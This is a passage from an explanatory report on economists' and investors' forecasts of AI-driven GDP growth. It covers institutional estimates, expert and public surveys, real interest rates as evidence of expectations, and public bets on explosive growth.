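| Moll and Imas | September 2026 | 4 to 5 percent, as a baseline | Next 10 to 15 years | Yes |
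| OECD | June 2025 | 0.4 to 1.3 points added to labour productivity growth | Ten years, in countries such as the US and Britain | No |
| IMF | April 2025 | 0.2 points added to productivity growth | Five years, in Europe | No |
| Acemoglu | April 2024 | 0.07 points added to TFP growth | Ten years | No |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table comes mostly from different assumptions about what AI will be able to do. Moll and Imas are the exception, since they also expect very capable AI.

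The low estimates share methods or inputs, so they support one another less than independent estimates would. The IMF study uses Acemoglu's formula and nearly the same inputs, including the assumption that AI is profitable to use on 23 percent of tasks. A European Central Bank estimate of 0.3 percentage points a year also uses his method, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model uses the same 23 percent. If that figure is too low, all of these estimates are too low.

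Some of the larger estimates also rely on earlier ones. The Bank for International Settlements projected that AI would make GDP almost 30 percent larger after ten years, but it assumed an extra 1.5 percentage points of annual productivity growth, based on work by Goldman Sachs and others. And people who build a model may not expect its results to come true. Ege Erdil, who started the GATE project, has said he doesn't personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

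Moll and Imas suspect that people in the AI industry extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy, and that some may believe what suits them. They recommend first asking how much richer people will be in fifteen years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich sounds like a lot, but it implies growth of 4.7 percent a year. Becoming ten times as rich would take 16.6 percent. This is a useful check on careless forecasts, but it relies on what seems normal, and normal experience is a poor guide if machines can replace workers.

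### What surveys ask, and what the answers mean

In October 2026 the Financial Times published a poll of 94 economists in Asia, the United States and Europe. Fifty-four percent said that many or almost all G20 countries would see significant gains in growth and productivity from AI over the next decade, according to *La economía mundial se encamina a un auge impulsado por IA*, Búsqueda's Spanish version of the article. Most did not expect a large or lasting rise in unemployment.

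The article gives no growth rate, and "significant" could mean something small. It cites World Bank figures in which world productivity growth slows from 1.4 percent a year in the 2000s to an expected 0.8 percent this decade. An economist who thought AI would only reverse that slowdown could reasonably call the gain significant, although it would add about half a percentage point to growth.

The Clark Center regularly polls prominent economists. Its *AI and Growth* poll asked whether AI would lead to a "substantial increase" in the growth of income per person in the US and Western Europe over ten years. Of the American panel, 46 percent agreed or strongly agreed, 47 percent were uncertain and 8 percent disagreed, with answers weighted by confidence. The European panel answered almost identically.

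In August 2026, Anthropic and the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 Americans about what AI can do, how much people will use it, how independently it will work, how much more productive it will make people, and how long displaced workers will need to find new jobs. It then put these answers into the model that Korinek and colleagues built for Anthropic's 2030 scenarios. The typical respondent's answers implied that GDP would be 10 percent higher by 2030 than it would be without AI, with unemployment of around 5 percent. About a tenth of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario.

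The 10 percent gain is the model's forecast rather than the public's, since none of the five questions asked about GDP. If that gain built up between mid-2026 and the start of 2030, growth would average nearly 5 percent a year. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public to forecast growth directly, their median answer was 2.4 percent. The surveys differ in their samples and dates, but the gap suggests that people can expect a lot from AI without expecting high GDP growth.

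### What economists expect if AI becomes very capable

The institute's survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, separates doubts about AI progress from doubts about its economic effects. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Ezra Karger and colleagues collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents first gave their actual growth forecasts, then forecast growth again assuming each of three levels of AI progress by 2030.

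In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and matches their current cost and reliability. It can finish years of research in months or days, replace any freelance programmer or customer service agent, and run robots that can help in any home or factory. Karger and colleagues told respondents that the scenario described what AI could do, and that laws, customs or practical difficulties might still delay its use. On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and slow progress 39 percent.

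| Median forecast of annual GDP growth | 2025–2029, as expected | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, as expected | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 percent | 3.3 percent | 2.5 percent | 3.5 percent |
| AI experts | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 3.0 percent | 5.3 percent |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 percent | 3.7 percent | 2.5 percent | 4.0 percent |
| General public | 2.4 percent | 3.5 percent | 2.8 percent | 4.5 percent |

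Forecasts therefore rise by about one percentage point when the economists assume very capable AI. Their doubts are mostly about the economy. In written explanations, they cited the decades firms took to absorb electricity and computers, ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

The forecasts for the late 2020s are a weak test, because the rapid version describes AI in 2030 and the growth figures cover the five years before it. The forecasts for the late 2040s are more informative. By then, firms would have had fifteen to twenty years to adopt machines that can do most physical and cognitive work cheaply, so slow adoption is a much less convincing explanation for the forecast of 3.5 percent growth. In Latham-Proença's calculation, growth reaches 7.7 percent when machines take over only half of the tasks people do now.

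The economists may have good reasons to distrust such calculations, but the survey itself may also have kept their forecasts low. It displayed past growth rates prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to them. The survey also took eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the experts invited finished it. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that resolve within about a year, which is limited evidence that they can forecast the 2040s.

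Respondents were also much less certain when they assumed rapid progress. For the late 2040s, the median economist saw a one in ten chance of growth of at least 7 percent, and the median AI expert saw the same chance of at least 9.3 percent.

The economists expect bigger changes in work and in the distribution of income and wealth than in GDP. If AI progresses rapidly, they forecast that the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62 to 55 percent by 2050, with roughly half of the fall due to AI. Workers' share of national income would drop from about 55 to 45 percent, and the richest tenth of households would own 80 percent of all wealth, up from 71 percent. GDP in 2050 would be only 25 percent larger than in their ordinary forecast.

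Karger and colleagues found that about 84 percent of the total variation in economists' growth forecasts for the late 2020s came from each forecaster's own uncertainty. Disagreement about what growth would be at a given level of AI progress accounted for 16 percent, and disagreement about the level of progress for only 0.3 percent. These results contradict Cunningham's earlier argument that people disagree about AI's effect on growth mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

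That last figure is so small partly because these economists expect rapid AI progress to raise growth so little. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 7 percent chance and another gives it 20 percent. If both think it would raise growth by one percentage point, their forecasts differ by 0.13 points. If both thought it would raise growth to 30 percent, the same disagreement would put their forecasts more than 3.5 points apart. Cunningham's view can therefore still be right about published forecasts, which assume AI systems ranging from GPT-4 to a machine that can do every job.

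### Whether interest rates show that investors expect a boom

Bond prices can be used to check what investors believe without asking them. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed such a test in a January 2023 essay and developed it in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*.

A family that expects to be four times as rich in fifteen years has little reason to save now, because an extra dollar will mean much less to it later. A family that expects AI to kill everyone has little reason to save either. If many people held either belief, borrowers would have to offer higher real interest rates (rates after subtracting expected inflation) to attract savings. In a simple version,

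real interest rate = impatience + growth in income per person + yearly risk of death for everyone

If people discount the future by 1 percent a year out of impatience and expect 2 percent growth, the real interest rate is 3 percent. If they instead expect 10 percent growth, or 2 percent growth and an 8 percent yearly risk of extinction, the rate is 11 percent. Chow and colleagues found that long-term real rates have tended to be higher where faster growth followed.

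Actual rates are far below 11 percent. During 2025, ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid around 2 percent above inflation, and thirty-year bonds paid around 2.5 percent. The ten-year rate had been about minus 1 percent in late 2021, but it rose mainly because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. A rate of 2 percent is also close to the level before the 2008 financial crisis.

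These figures are good evidence that investors do not regard a boom as nearly certain, but much weaker evidence about whether they see a smaller chance of one. Suppose income per person grows by 2 percent a year for ten years, then by either 2 or 10 percent a year for the next twenty. The table shows the thirty-year real interest rate, assuming that a dollar means half as much to someone who is twice as rich and ignoring impatience.

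| Chance of the boom | Thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 percent |
| 20 percent | 2.6 percent |
| 50 percent | 3.7 percent |
| 100 percent | 7.3 percent |

A 20 percent chance adds only 0.6 points, which would be easy to miss among the effects of inflation, central banks and government borrowing. Even a 20 percent chance of extinction would add about three quarters of a point, because the bond would still have an 80 percent chance of keeping its full value. Its price would therefore fall by at most a fifth, spread over thirty years.

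The test also treats everyone as one household that shares the gains. A worker who expects AI to take her job has a strong reason to save more, which pushes interest rates down. This objection is serious because most models of rapid growth predict that labour's share of income will fall. New products could also lower rates by giving rich people more reasons to want money later. But heavy borrowing to build data centres can raise rates even if nobody expects explosive growth.

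Investors may also be wrong. Someone who thinks so can bet on interest rates rising, but may wait many years to profit, and would not profit at all if AI kills everyone.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined how US bond yields changed around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Yields on long-term government and corporate bonds typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. They interpret this as a sign that investors came to expect slower consumption growth, or to consider extreme outcomes such as extinction or enormous abundance less likely.

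This can happen during rapid progress because bond prices respond to surprises. If investors had expected an even better model, an impressive release could make a boom seem less likely. The result therefore does not show how much growth they expected overall. There were also few releases, and other news can outweigh their effect over several weeks. Yields fell sharply in late 2023, for example, as investors began to expect interest rate cuts, so any model released at the time would appear to have lowered them.

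### A bet on growth of 15 percent by 2033

Moll has bet money on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms, which the parties agreed in August 2026 on the social network X. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho.

MacAskill's side wins the bet if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. The stakes rise with inflation, and nobody has to pay in advance.

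At these odds, each side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent, so someone could take Moll's side without thinking such growth is extremely unlikely, as he does. The odds are also an imperfect measure of belief because money would be worth less to people in a boom. MacAskill has partly avoided this problem by directing any winnings to charity.

Because the bet depends on growth in a single year, its result could be misleading whichever side wins. If GDP per person grew by 14 percent every year from 2027 to 2033, it would end up 2.5 times as large, and Moll would still win. A one-time surge could make him lose, even if growth then returned to 2 percent. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, growth of 15.4 percent comes to roughly 15 percent per person, which is close to the bet's threshold. For results between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the terms require waiting for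 the government's third estimate.

*Explosive Growth Bet* describes an earlier bet, between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, that allows more time. Barnett wins if either world output or world energy consumption exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30 percent in any year before 2043. The energy condition would cover a boom in factories and robots that GDP figures missed, but not one that came mainly from better software or medicine.
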